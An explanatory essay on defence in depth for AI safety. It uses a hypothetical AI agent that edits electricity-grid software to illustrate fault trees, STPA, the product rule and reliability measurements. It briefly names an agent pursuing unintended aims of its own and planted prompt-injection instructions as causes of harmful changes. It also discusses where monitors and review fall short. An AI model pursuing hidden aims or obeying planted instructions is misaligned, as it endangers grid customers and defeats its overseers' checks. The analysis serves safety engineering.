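# Do many small improvements make an AI system reliably safe?

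## The question and the terms needed to answer it

AI safety, in its technical sense, is the work of keeping AI systems from causing serious harm. No developer of advanced AI has a method that guarantees this. Developers instead combine partial methods. They train a model to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests, filter its inputs and outputs, use a second model to monitor the first, and ask a person to approve the most important actions. Each method works some of the time. The question is whether enough of these modest improvements add up to a system that people can rely on, and how anyone could tell.

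Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, describe an older "unitary model" of AI safety, in which researchers look for one extremely dependable technique. They write that a different outlook now seems more prominent, in which researchers accept that every technique fails in some cases and use several. They cite OpenAI, which lists this approach among its core safety principles, and Google DeepMind, which appeals to it when discussing deliberate misuse of its models.

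Several improvements together can reduce risk a great deal or hardly more than one alone, depending on how much they overlap. Suppose a team makes ten improvements, and each one, tested alone, removes a tenth of the risk. If each removes a different tenth, no risk remains. If each removes a tenth of whatever the others left, about 35% remains (0.9 multiplied by itself ten times). If all ten remove the same tenth, as ten successive patches against one trick might, 90% remains and nine of the improvements add nothing. In all three cases, the team could truthfully report that it made ten improvements and that each cut risk by 10% when tested alone.

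"Reliably" needs a scale too. Engineers often count nines, so a safeguard that works in 90% of cases has one nine and one that works in 99.9% of cases has three. Commercial aviation has about seven. In Windows on Theory's *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), the Harvard computer scientist Boaz Barak puts the rate at about one fatal accident in 16 million flights, and notes that deaths per passenger-kilometre took 50 years to fall roughly a hundredfold. Aviation shows that an industry can reach that level, but Barak offers the comparison mostly as a warning. AI developers do not have 50 years, and they cannot track a single outcome such as "landed safely", because a general-purpose system can go wrong in about as many ways as human intelligence can.

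### An agent that edits grid software

In a hypothetical case with round numbers, a company that runs an electricity grid uses an AI agent (a model that uses software tools to carry out tasks, not just answer questions) to edit the grid's software. The agent does 10,000 tasks a year. It might adjust the threshold at which a circuit breaker trips, or fix a bug in the program that forecasts demand.

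In 1 task in 1,000, the agent proposes a harmful change, such as one that would cut off customers or disable an alarm if it went live. This happens an average of ten times a year. The agent might have misread a request, followed an instruction that an outsider planted in a file it opened, or pursued an aim of its own that its developers never intended. We leave the cause open for now, but it will matter later.

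Three checks stand between a proposal and the running grid:

- A second AI model reads the proposed change and can reject it.
- Fixed rules, written as ordinary code, block certain kinds of change outright, such as any edit that switches off an alarm.
- A human engineer reads the change and approves or refuses it.

A change goes live only if all three checks let it pass. Each check misses 10% of harmful changes, which is its *miss rate*, the share of harmful actions that a safeguard fails to stop. This is the rate the company would find if it ran that check alone on all harmful changes, not just on those the other checks had let through, which may be harder to catch. Any one check working alone would therefore let about one harmful change a year reach the grid.

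The numbers so far aren't enough to work out how often harm gets through all three. We also need to know whether the changes that the second model misses tend to be the same ones that the engineer mistakenly approves.

### Parts, arrangements and shared failures

A *component* is any part of the system, technical or human, that can affect safety by working or failing. The agent, the checks, the engineer and the server that runs the second model are all components. A *safeguard*, or layer, is a component whose job is to prevent or catch a harmful action. The server is not a safeguard, but its failure could matter a lot if the company's software lets changes through whenever the second model doesn't reply.

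Components can combine in two basic ways. In a *series arrangement*, every component must succeed for the whole to succeed. The steps of the human check form a series arrangement, since the change has to reach the engineer, the screen has to display all of it, and the engineer has to understand what it does. In a *redundant arrangement*, one working safeguard is enough to prevent harm. The three checks on the grid agent form a redundant arrangement, since any of them can stop a change.

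Series and redundant arrangements are easy to confuse, because a company may well run its checks one after another, which sounds like a series in everyday speech. The difference depends on what a single failure does to the whole system, regardless of the order in which the checks run. Adding a part can therefore make the system more or less safe. A component added in series gives it another way to fail, while a redundant safeguard gives it another chance to stop the harm.

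*Independence* means that one component's failure does not change the probability that another fails. If the engineer is independent of the second model, the engineer misses 10% of the harmful changes that the model missed, the same as of any others. Suppose instead that the engineer misses 60% of the changes that the model missed, but few enough of the rest that the engineer's overall miss rate is still 10%. A test of the engineer alone would give the same result, but the two checks together would be far weaker. Independence depends on how safeguards fail in relation to each other, so testing them one at a time cannot establish it.

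A *coincident failure* occurs when two or more components fail on the same case. Independent safeguards sometimes have coincident failures by chance. If coincident failures happen more often than chance would explain, that suggests a *common cause*, a single condition that makes several components fail together. *When is defense in depth unhelpful?* (Oscar Delaney, posting as OscarD, 2025) gives the example of a building whose alarms, cameras and digital locks all draw on one power supply, so cutting that supply disables all of them.

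The 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident had the same structure on a much larger scale. According to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International, the plant's engineered systems appear to have performed remarkably well even in conditions considerably beyond those they were designed for. But layered protection had been applied in a rudimentary way that proved inadequate, particularly through the single-failure criterion, a design rule that requires a safety system to keep working after any one of its parts fails. The tsunami was a common cause that overwhelmed the defences together.

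In the grid company, the equivalent could be an ordinary code comment. The agent, like human programmers, writes comments next to its code to explain what it does. A comment that wrongly describes a change as routine might mislead both the second model and the engineer, since both read it. The fixed rules apply only to the code, so the comment would not affect them.

### Defence in depth and the Swiss cheese picture

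*Defence in depth* means using several safeguards so that a system stays safe even if some of them fail. The phrase comes from military strategy. In OscarD's example, a country protects its capital by spreading its budget across several defences, such as intelligence, armed forces and allies. Nuclear engineers later made the idea a formal requirement, and their definitions are stricter than most uses of the phrase in AI.

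The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) describes defence in depth in its 2022 glossary as consecutive levels of protection, all of which would have to fail before people or the environment came to harm. The aim is that no single technical, human or organisational failure can cause harm. The agency calls the "independent effectiveness of the different levels of defence" a "necessary element". On this reading, a row of safeguards that all fail together does not count as defence in depth. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission likewise asks, in *Defense-in-depth*, for layers that are both independent and redundant, so that operators never rely exclusively on one of them, however robust it is.

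The IAEA levels also differ in purpose. The first keeps the plant in normal operation, the second detects and corrects departures from normal, and the third uses safety systems to prevent damage to the reactor core. If those fail, the fourth limits the severe accident, and the fifth uses emergency action off the site to reduce the consequences of any release of radiation. The grid example is less complete, because all three of its checks try to stop a bad change before it goes live. It has no way to detect a fault on the running grid or restore the old software, and a real operator would want both.

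The same glossary has a separate definition for security, where the layers are barriers that someone has to overcome or get around. AI developers need both senses because some harmful changes will be accidents and some may come from an opponent looking for a way past the checks.

Most people learn about defence in depth through a picture that James Reason, a British psychologist, proposed to explain accidents in complex systems. Each barrier is a slice of Swiss cheese, and its weaknesses are the holes. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* (2005) describes the version that hospitals use, in which the holes open and close at random and a patient is harmed when they all happen to line up. The picture has been very popular. In 2000, Ronald Westrum, a safety expert, told an American advisory committee that he had attended a conference where six speakers in a row showed cheese diagrams.

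Reason distinguished two kinds of hole. A 2023 review, *How Metaphors of Organizational Accidents and Their Graphical Representations*, explains them as active failures, which are errors or violations by front-line workers, and latent failures, which come from earlier poor management decisions or flawed design. An engineer who skims a change and approves it commits an active failure. A manager who allows two minutes for each approval creates a latent one, and the same hurry may have led the manager to create others by buying the cheaper second model and putting off updating the rules.

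The diagram can mislead because it looks the same whether or not the holes move at random. If they do, each extra slice makes a clear path through the stack rarer. But slices cut next to each other from the same block have holes in nearly the same places, so another slice adds very little protection.

### Who expects partial measures to be enough

Barak claims that partial measures are necessary, which is a weaker claim than that they are sufficient. In 2025 he wrote on the blog Windows on Theory that no "magic" insight will solve AI safety and that it will require defence in depth. In a 2026 post there, *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs*, he wrote that alignment (getting models to do what their developers intend) has been improving as models become more capable, but not by enough to match the higher stakes. He expects the remaining improvement to come from many rounds of experiment.

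Transformer's 2026 article *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that recent progress has reassured other researchers. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, formerly of the safety organisations FAR.AI and Redwood Research, quit his job because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. In his post *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?*, he writes that "the tools we have now will probably suffice", though he says he is not fully convinced and that developers should still take the obvious precautions. David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress in alignment.

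Several people in the same Transformer article are more guarded. Jan Leike, who leads the Alignment Science team at the AI developer Anthropic, said that researchers were still working "on easy mode" because models were not yet really superhuman. Evan Hubinger, also at Anthropic, and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, likewise think the test of current methods will be whether they work on systems much smarter than people.

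Dung and Mai prefer defence in depth to any single technique, but they tentatively conclude that many of today's alignment techniques would fail under the same conditions. Delaney, writing as OscarD, says that defence in depth is "not always the right frame", especially against an intelligent adversary when the defences share weaknesses.

These are mostly views about the whole field, and several concern the survival of humanity. The grid company can't use a 5–8% chance of extinction to decide whether to switch on its agent. For that it needs a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The main claim would be about how many harmful changes may reach the grid in a year. It would depend on other claims, each supported by tests or records. One of these might be that the engineer catches nine in ten harmful changes, and still catches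 nine in ten of those the second model missed. An inspector who doubts the conclusion can then say which of these claims is wrong.

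## State the safety claim and map how the parts combine

The grid company's safety case needs a main claim that could be shown to be false. "The system is safer now" doesn't meet that requirement because it doesn't specify which harm the company means, how much of that harm it will accept, or how heavily and for how long it will use the agent. Published templates also omit some of these details. The top-level claim in *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) is that a system, used within its defined scope, will achieve its intended outcomes "without introducing unacceptable risks", which leaves the company to decide which risks are unacceptable.

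Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, tell analysts to keep the word "unsafe" out of their descriptions of hazards. "Aircraft experiences unsafe flight" is circular, whereas anyone with a radar record can check whether two aircraft came closer than the minimum separation. They also distinguish a loss, such as a death, from a hazard, which is a state of the system that would lead to a loss in bad enough conditions. The operators of a nuclear plant can't control the wind, but they can control whether radioactive material gets out. The grid company can't control the weather, so it does better to count harmful changes that go live than to count blackouts. Its claim might be:

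> Over the next twelve months, harmful changes will go live at an average rate of no more than one every ten years, provided the agent does no more than 10,000 tasks a year and the current model and three checks stay in place.

The company has chosen to tolerate one missed harmful change every ten years, though a regulator might want a stricter limit. The agent proposes about ten harmful changes a year and the limit is 0.1 a year, so the three checks together can miss at most 1 in 100. Each check alone misses 1 in 10.

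Aircraft regulators work backwards in much the same way. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, start from the requirement that a catastrophic failure should not be expected in the whole operational life of all aircraft of one type. That is between 100 million and a billion flights of about 90 minutes each, which implies a failure rate of roughly one in a billion per hour. They add that much recent work has succeeded in making AI more reliable but does not amount to assurance, which requires a justified claim that failures will stay below some bound.

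The claim also needs a defined scope. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) says to state what is inside the system, what counts as its environment, what is out of scope, and how the system may change during the period. In its example, a firm called RobotCorp uses an AI coding agent, and the system boundary includes monitoring for attacks by that agent on systems other than the codebase. The grid company should likewise ask whether its agent could reach the running grid by some other route. The claim is limited to the "current model" because a more capable model can weaken a safeguard that worked on its predecessor.

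### Drawing the fault tree

A fault tree works backwards from the failure that the analyst wants to prevent, called the *top event*. The events that could cause it go below it, joined by gates. An AND gate means that all the events under it must happen, and an OR gate means that any one of them is enough. For the grid agent, the tree could look like this.

A harmful change goes live, by either of two routes (OR):

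- Through the checks, which requires all of the following (AND):
  - The agent produces a harmful change.
  - The second model lets it through, because it misjudges the change or because it doesn't reply and the software treats silence as approval (OR).
  - The fixed rules let it through, because no rule covers that kind of change.
  - The engineer lets it through, because the software skips the approval step, the screen hides part of the change, or the engineer misunderstands it (OR).
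- Around the checks, which requires both of the following (AND):
  - The agent produces a harmful change.
  - The agent's account can write directly to the running grid.

Because the tree shows failures, the steps of the engineer's review, which are in series, appear under an OR gate, and the three redundant checks appear under an AND gate. The company described every change as passing through all three checks, and its description left out the route around them. If the company confirms that the account doesn't have the access to bypass the checks, it can remove that branch.

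Analysts then reduce the tree to its *minimal cut sets*. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) defines one as the smallest combination of component failures that will cause the top event. This tree has seven minimal cut sets. Six involve getting past all the checks (two ways past the second model, one past the rules, three past the engineer), and each needs four things to go wrong. The seventh needs only two, a harmful change and an account with too much access. If a company improves its second model but leaves that access open, those two failures can still cause the top event.

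Some improvements do nothing to support the safety claim. Suppose the company buys a more reliable server for the agent's task queue. When the queue fails, the agent stops working and no change goes live, so the server is in none of the cut sets. Halving its breakdowns may be worth the money, but it doesn't change the rate of harmful changes per task. Improving a part that is on a path to harm can also do little. Suppose the engineer misses ten in every hundred harmful changes, nine through misunderstanding and one because the screen cut off the text. A perfect screen would lower the miss rate only from 10% to 9%.

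Analysts model each basic event separately from the structure of the tree, and *Basic Computations in Fault Tree Analysis* (2025) notes that quantitative results rely heavily on how they do this. The structure can also be disputed. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), experts on catastrophic AI risk often disagree about how the scenarios would unfold as well as about the probabilities. The grid company has an easier job because it can at least look up how its own approval process works.

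### When the parts work and the system fails

Nearly every branch of that tree ends with some part doing its job badly. Bloomfield and Rushby call such accidents *component failures* and contrast them with *system failures*, which come from unanticipated interactions among components that each meet their requirements. Those requirements may be wrong. Their examples of system failures include Three Mile Island, the Boeing 737 MAX crashes and the failure of the European rocket Ariane 5.

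Ariane 5 first flew on 4 June 1996 and exploded about 40 seconds after the flight sequence began. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to the units that measured the rocket's position and movement. The rocket had two, one active and one on standby, with identical hardware and software. The designers had taken the software almost unchanged from Ariane 4, where it worked well.

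One function in that software aligned the unit before launch. It had no use after lift-off, but a requirement left over from Ariane 4 kept it running for about 40 seconds of flight, so that crews could restart a countdown quickly after a late hold. Ariane 5 picked up horizontal speed much faster than Ariane 4, so the function produced a number too large for a 16-bit format, and the software raised an error when it tried to convert the number. The specification required the unit to report any error, save a record and shut down the processor.

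The standby unit shut down first. The active one did the same within a tenth of a second and sent out a diagnostic pattern, which the main computer read as flight data. The computer swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go, and the rocket turned sharply against the airflow and broke up.

The designers had planned for random hardware faults, where shutting down made sense because the other unit could take over. The board wrote that the supplier "was only following the specification given to it" and that two healthy units were switched off as a result. It also called the cause a systematic software design error, so the parts were not flawless. Engineers had looked at seven variables that might cause such an error and protected four. They left the other three unprotected, partly to limit the load on the processor and partly because they reasoned, wrongly in this case, that the values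 could never grow too large.

Testing each part separately had missed the fault. Engineers tested the units under harsher conditions than Ariane 5 was expected to produce, but never with Ariane 5's trajectory, because the project partners had agreed to leave the trajectory out of the units' requirements. Simulations of the whole flight used specially written software instead of the real units. The board concluded that a ground test with simulated flight signals would have exposed the fault.

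Commercial aviation has a similar record. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2024), Bloomfield and Rushby report that investigators have attributed every accident of a modern aircraft to safety requirements that didn't deal with the hazards, and none to a failure to build the system to those requirements. The engineers of the 737 MAX, for example, had not dealt with the danger of a fault in a single sensor. A high score for each safeguard is therefore weak evidence about the safety of the whole system. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses the term "abstraction error" for the mistake of treating an evaluation of one component as enough to judge the risk of the system. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) holds that even full knowledge that a component operates correctly would not be enough.

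The sociologist Charles Perrow called such accidents "normal" because some systems produce them by their nature, even if rarely. This happens when the parts can interact in ways nobody foresees and one event leads to the next too quickly for anyone to step in. In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025), Bloomfield and Rushby likewise attribute system failures to "overall complexity and coupling", meaning how complex the system is and how tightly its parts depend on each other. They expect AI to make this worse as it becomes embedded in its social surroundings, because the real system is then wider than its designers think.

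On this view, a new safeguard adds a risk that its own test score doesn't measure. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a fire-suppression system, which reduces the danger of fire but brings new hazards if it fails. Safeguards may still be worth adding, but the company has to analyse the grid system again after adding one.

### Searching for hazards with STPA

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), developed by the engineer Nancy Leveson, is a way to look for accidents of this kind before they happen. It treats safety as a control problem, in which people and programs give commands, receive feedback, and act on a picture of the situation that may be out of date. Leveson and Thomas divide the work into four steps.

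Analysts first list losses and hazards, then turn each hazard into a constraint. The grid company's first constraint would be that no harmful change may go live. Its second would be that if one does, staff must detect and reverse it before customers lose power. The company has nothing yet that meets the second constraint.

Next they draw the control structure, with commands going down and feedback going up. The manager sets the engineer's workload, the engineer approves or refuses the agent's changes, and the released software controls the breakers. The drawing should also show what information each controller receives. If the engineer sees the proposed edit but not the grid's current settings, that gap is already a finding.

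The third step is to ask how each command could cause a hazard. Thomas (2013) lists four ways: a necessary command isn't given, someone gives an unsafe one, a command comes too early or too late, or it stops too soon or lasts too long. For instance, an engineer might fail to halt the agent after a fault, or might halt it but restart it before anyone has found the cause.

Finally, the analysts write scenarios that explain why this would happen. Suppose the agent raises the load at which one line's breaker trips on Monday, which is safe because a second line carries part of the load. On Thursday it edits a schedule to switch the second line off at night, which would also be safe if the breaker still had its old setting. The engineer approves both edits, but the reference sheet still shows the old setting on Thursday. Now the first line can overheat before its breaker trips. Each edit looked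 harmless to the people and programs that checked it, and the fault tree has no branch for two reasonable edits that are harmful together.

Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, found the same weakness in a more realistic setting. They used public documents to reconstruct how a typical AI developer might use a coding agent internally, and analysed it with STPA and two related methods. In their reconstruction, code review judged changes one at a time and nothing tracked their cumulative effect on security policy. They questioned whether a monitor that takes 30 minutes to respond can keep up with an agent that acts much faster. They also found a named authority that could expand a model's deployment but none that could reduce it. These are gaps in what developers publish, and a developer may have filled them privately.

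It is harder to say how much better STPA is than older methods. Leveson and Thomas write that in every comparison it found all the scenarios that methods such as fault trees found, and many more, but they are promoting their own method. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, applied STPA to a published sketch of an AI safety case and concluded that it can identify causes that unstructured analysis may miss, but unstructured analysis is easier to improve on than fault trees. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that different analysts would plausibly draw different control structures and find different hazards.

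STPA also produces a list of scenarios without probabilities, so it can't show that harmful changes will happen less than once in ten years. The company needs both methods. It can use STPA to look for branches missing from the tree, and the tree to organise the calculation.

### Safer tasks, and more of them

The claim limits the agent to 10,000 tasks a year because the expected number of harmful changes is the rate per task multiplied by the number of tasks. Suppose the company just meets its target, with one harmful change going live per 100,000 tasks, or 0.1 a year. Better training then halves the rate to one per 200,000, and the company triples the agent's work to 30,000 tasks a year. It should now expect 0.15 harmful changes a year, 50% more than before, because halving the rate offsets only a doubling of use.

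The real result could be worse, because the rate may not stay constant. If one engineer reviews every change over 250 eight-hour days, they have 12 minutes per task at 10,000 tasks a year, but only four at 30,000. With four minutes, the engineer will probably miss a larger share of problems. Tripling the work may still be the right decision, since the extra tasks have value too, but the safety claim would no longer hold and the company should have to make a new one.

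The agent's permissions can grow as well as its workload. A company that trusts its checks might let the agent edit protective equipment, when before it edited only forecasts. A single failure would then do more damage. *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, a philosophy paper by Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, builds on this point to argue more generally that, under certain assumptions, safety measures for AI are actively dangerous.

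They ask the reader to imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk. The chalk will help her climb higher but won't prevent the fall, so anyone who hands it over turns broken bones into a death. The version for AI has four premises:

- A safety failure will occur, meaning an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
- The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse we should expect the outcome to be.
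- Safety measures raise the expected power of AI at that first failure.
- If we expect an action to make things worse, we shouldn't take it.

It follows that we shouldn't provide the safety measures. The paper doesn't extend this to sterilising surgical instruments or to aircraft maintenance checklists, because clean scalpels don't obviously become more dangerous over time.

They discuss three families of reply. They answer optimists, who deny that failure is certain, by arguing that making disasters rarer doesn't help, because it postpones the next one until AI is more powerful. Safety would have to improve faster than the danger grows. They doubt that it can, because every measure depends on fallible people and devices, each step closer to perfection is harder, and even if safety kept pace with danger on average, a temporary lapse could be disastrous.

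This seems the weakest part of the argument. Imperfect safety doesn't make failure certain. If the chance of disaster is 10% this year and halves every year after that, the total chance stays below 20% forever. But severity also matters, as the paper argues. If the damage from a disaster doubled each year while its probability halved, the expected damage would be about the same every year, and the total would grow without limit. The dispute is therefore about whether the probability falls faster than the damage grows, and the paper offers analogies on this rather than measurements.

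Other critics propose limiting the damage from failures, as a net would for the climber. Cappelen and colleagues think that the same obstacles apply, and that mitigation may also delay failures until they are worse. But they concede that some measures both make failures less likely and limit the damage. Handles fixed to the rock help prevent a fall and give a falling climber something to grab, and they say that climbing with them "could be a great idea". An automatic way to restore the grid's old software might be a similar measure.

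The remaining replies, grouped as holism, look beyond the first failure. One is that a worse first failure might teach us more, which the paper finds doubtful. Another is that the benefits of AI might outweigh even a catastrophe, which it considers a gamble. The paper concedes more to a third case, in which a terrorist plans to destroy a village, then a town, then a city, and we can save only the village. Saving it makes the first successful attack larger, but is plainly right. The paper accepts that the net effect of safety measures is complicated if catastrophe is coming anyway. It adds that the measures could still bring catastrophe forward, because AI that seems safe attracts funding, which speeds up progress towards dangerous AI.

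The grid company can protect itself against much of this by writing the agent's permissions into the claim, next to the limit on tasks. Then a safer agent doesn't get more power until someone has redone the analysis. This protects one company but doesn't settle the worry about funding across the industry, because a developer's safety record may help pay for a stronger model that no existing claim covers.

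## Calculate the odds when every part must succeed

The grid company's fault tree shows which failures lead to harm, but it has no numbers yet. A series arrangement is the easiest place to start because a single failure spoils the result. Suppose one of the agent's tasks takes 100 steps, such as opening a file, looking up a setting, editing a line, and running a test. The agent completes the task correctly only if it gets every step right.

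### The product rule

The chance that any two steps both succeed is the chance that the first succeeds multiplied by the chance that the second succeeds given that the first did. If the steps are independent, this is the product of their two success rates. The same reasoning extends to more steps, so if n independent steps each succeed with probability p, they all succeed with probability pⁿ, which is known as the product rule.

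An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 37% of its 100-step tasks. Halving its error rate to 0.5% per step raises that to 61%. To complete 99% of the tasks, it can make only about one error in 10,000 steps.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) rearranges the rule to calculate how many steps a task can have before its success rate falls below a level s: ln(s)/ln(p). The last column here uses s = 50%.

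| Success per step | Success over 100 steps | Steps the agent can complete half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 69 |
| 99.5% | 61% | 138 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 99% | 6,931 |

They argue that tests made of short tasks can therefore make progress look slower than it is. A model that improves from 99% to 99.9% gains less than one point on such a test, but it can now do tasks ten times as long.

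A year of operation is also a series, since a clean year requires all 10,000 tasks to end without a harmful change going live. If the company exactly meets its limit of one such change per 100,000 tasks, and the tasks are independent, it has a 90% chance of a clean year. That limit averages out to one harmful change every ten years, but the chance of at least one in any given decade is 63%, so a manager can't count on ten clean years.

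### Rare failures add up

You can estimate the chance that at least one part fails by adding up the parts' failure rates. The true chance is never higher than this sum, and the two are close when the sum is small. For five independent parts that each fail 1% of the time, the sum is 5% and the true chance is 4.9%. The estimate is poor when the sum is large: for 100 such parts, the sum is 100% but the true chance is 63%.

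So improvements to parts in series add up. Suppose the company has traced the grid agent's ten harmful proposals per year to five causes. A year passes without a harmful proposal only if none of the five causes produces one, so the causes are in series and we can add their rates.

| Cause | Share of the total | Harmful proposals a year | After a tenfold cut in the top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misread request | 50% | 5.0 | 0.5 |
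| Instruction planted by an outsider | 30% | 3.0 | 0.3 |
| Out-of-date data about the grid | 10% | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Faulty software tool | 5% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Unexplained | 5% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Total | 100% | 10.0 | 1.9 |

The number of harmful proposals can't fall below the number caused by the largest untreated problem. If the company eliminates the four smaller causes but does nothing about misread requests, it still gets five harmful proposals a year.

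In the last column, the company has cut its three biggest problems by 90%, but the total has fallen by only 81%, from 10 to 1.9. The two causes it ignored have grown from a tenth of the total to more than half. One of them is "unexplained", so the next improvement has to begin with an investigation.

When failures are common, the value of improving one step depends on all the other steps in the series. Suppose a company raises one step's success rate from 90% to 99%. If there is a 95% chance that all the other steps succeed, the whole system's success rate rises from about 86% to 94%. If that chance is only 20%, the system's success rate rises from 18% to about 20%.

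The economist Michael Kremer built a theory of economic development on this effect in 1993. He named it after the O-ring, the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In his model a product keeps its value only if every worker does their part properly, so a careful worker is worth most to a firm whose other workers are also careful. Kremer used this to explain why highly skilled people tend to work together, and why modest differences in skill between countries can produce large differences in income.

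### When the steps are not independent

If two steps each succeed 90% of the time and are independent, both succeed 81% of the time. If the second step instead succeeds in 95% of the runs where the first does, both succeed 85.5% of the time, even though each step still has a 90% success rate overall. The joint rate rises because more of the failures happen in the same runs, which leaves more runs with no failure. If the two steps always failed together, the joint success rate would be 90%, and if they never failed together, it would be 80%.

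The same limits apply to any number of steps. The chance that every step succeeds can't be higher than the success rate of the weakest step. It also can't be lower than 1 minus the sum of the failure rates, or zero if that's negative. For 100 steps at 99%, the range is 0% to 99%, which is too wide to be useful. For 100 steps at 99.99%, it is 99% to 99.99%. So if the failures in a series are rare enough, the company can make its case without knowing how they depend on each other. It can't do this with redundant safeguards, because harm gets through when they fail together.

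Uncertainty about the success rate has a similar effect to correlation. Suppose the company has bought an agent and doesn't know how well it suits the work. It is equally likely to get 99.9% or 98.1% of steps right, which averages to 99%. The better agent would complete 90% of 100-step tasks and the worse one 15%, for an average of 53%, compared with the 37% that the table gives for a 99% step success rate. Positive correlation helps here because the errors are concentrated in the worse agent's runs instead of spread across all runs. A test of single steps would show 99% either way, so the company couldn't use it to determine whether to expect 37% or 53%.

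This works only if the variation is between agents or between tasks. If every task contains 50 steps at 99.9% reliability and 50 at 98.1%, the success rate is 36.5%, slightly worse than if all the steps were at 99%.

In this example, the unknown agent gets through the first 50 steps 67% of the time. When it does, it gets through the next 50 steps 79% of the time. The second rate is higher because a run that survives the first half probably belongs to the better agent, not because the agent has learned anything along the way.

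### The multiple stage fallacy

People also use the product rule to argue that something is unlikely. In August 2015, the forecaster Nate Silver's article "Trump's Six Stages of Doom" gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination, close to the 1.6% that six hurdles at 50% each would give. Trump won the nomination the following year. Yudkowsky's *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* calls the article a clear example of a general mistake, in which someone lists many stages that an outcome must pass through, gives each a moderate probability and multiplies them to get a tiny one.

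He sees three things going wrong. The most important, which *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) quotes, is that forecasters fail to multiply conditional probabilities. To judge whether a candidate will pass the fifth stage, you have to assume the candidate has already passed four and is evidently stronger than you thought. The unknown agent's 79% is also a conditional probability, and someone who used 67% for both halves would get the wrong answer. Another problem is that a listed stage may be unnecessary because there is a way round it.

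The third is that people are reluctant to give any stage a very high probability. *Multiple Stage Fallacy* notes that by late March 2016 prediction markets gave Trump a 75% chance of winning the Republican nomination. This must have meant something like an 80% chance of winning enough delegates and then a 90% chance of surviving the convention. Without the market, 90% might have sounded overconfident. The effect grows with the number of stages. If ten stages each have a 97% chance of success, the chance that all succeed is 74%, but a cautious forecaster who gives each stage only 90% will say 35%.

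If every stage is necessary and the conditional probabilities are right, their product is right, even when there are many stages and the product is very small. Someone who distrusts the answer should say which probability is too low or which stage can be avoided. "Multiple stage fallacy" is a useful warning to check the inputs, but citing it without challenging any of them is a poor rebuttal.

*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* describes the opposite mistake, in which someone makes an event look likely by listing many separate ways for it to happen and overestimating each one a little. Ten independent routes at 10% each give a 65% chance that at least one occurs, but at 3% each they give 26%. The grid company can make both mistakes in one fault tree, by multiplying separately measured miss rates at the AND gates and by exaggerating the danger with a long list of causes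 under an OR gate. Anyone who multiplies their confidence in the separate claims of a safety case needs to take the same care.

### How far AI agents get

The success rates so far have been invented. The best-known measurements of real agents come from *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page that the research organisation METR updates as it tests new models. METR times human experts on software tasks, runs AI agents on the same tasks, and fits a curve of each agent's success rate against the time the human needed. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. A two-hour horizon refers to the human's time, not the agent's, and agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

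AI systems can complete only much shorter tasks when they must succeed more reliably. In METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon, because measuring one would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty ones could change the result. The estimates are already sensitive to the choice of tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which introduced a larger set, raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55% and lowered the one for a version of GPT-4 by 57%. In May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

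The grid company would want to know about success rates of 99% or 99.9%, so it needs to extrapolate. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) proposed the simplest method, which assumes a constant chance of failure for each minute that the task would take a person. This is the product rule with minutes in place of steps. The 50% horizon then works like the half-life of a radioactive substance, and doubling the length of a task squares the success rate. An agent with a 16-hour horizon would succeed 99% of the time only on tasks of up to 14 minutes, and 99.9% of the time only on tasks of up to 83 seconds.

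The rule predicts that the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the original paper, the horizons were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of about a quarter, which Ord thought close enough given the noise. The rule fit people less well. They succeeded about half the time on 1.5-hour tasks. With a constant failure rate, their success rate would fall to 0.4% at 12 hours, which is eight half-lives (Ord puts it at 6.25%, apparently a slip), but it stayed above 20%. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting earlier mistakes, but also that the data might mix people of different ability.

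Ord later withdrew the assumption of a constant failure rate, after a new analysis fitted a Weibull curve, in which an extra parameter, k, lets the rate change during a task. If k is 1 the rate is constant, and if it is below 1 the rate falls. The estimates clustered around 0.6 for AI models and were about 0.37 for people. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord concluded that agents become less likely to fail the further they get. For a fixed 50% horizon, they therefore do better than he had thought on very long tasks and worse on short ones. With k at 0.6, the agent with a 16-hour horizon reaches 99% reliability only on tasks of up to 50 seconds, compared with the 14 minutes implied by a constant rate.

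METR's curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull curve, and their estimates of the 99% horizon differ by a factor of 20. Ord now calls these horizons "deeply uncertain". That seems right, so neither curve can supply a high-reliability figure for a safety case.

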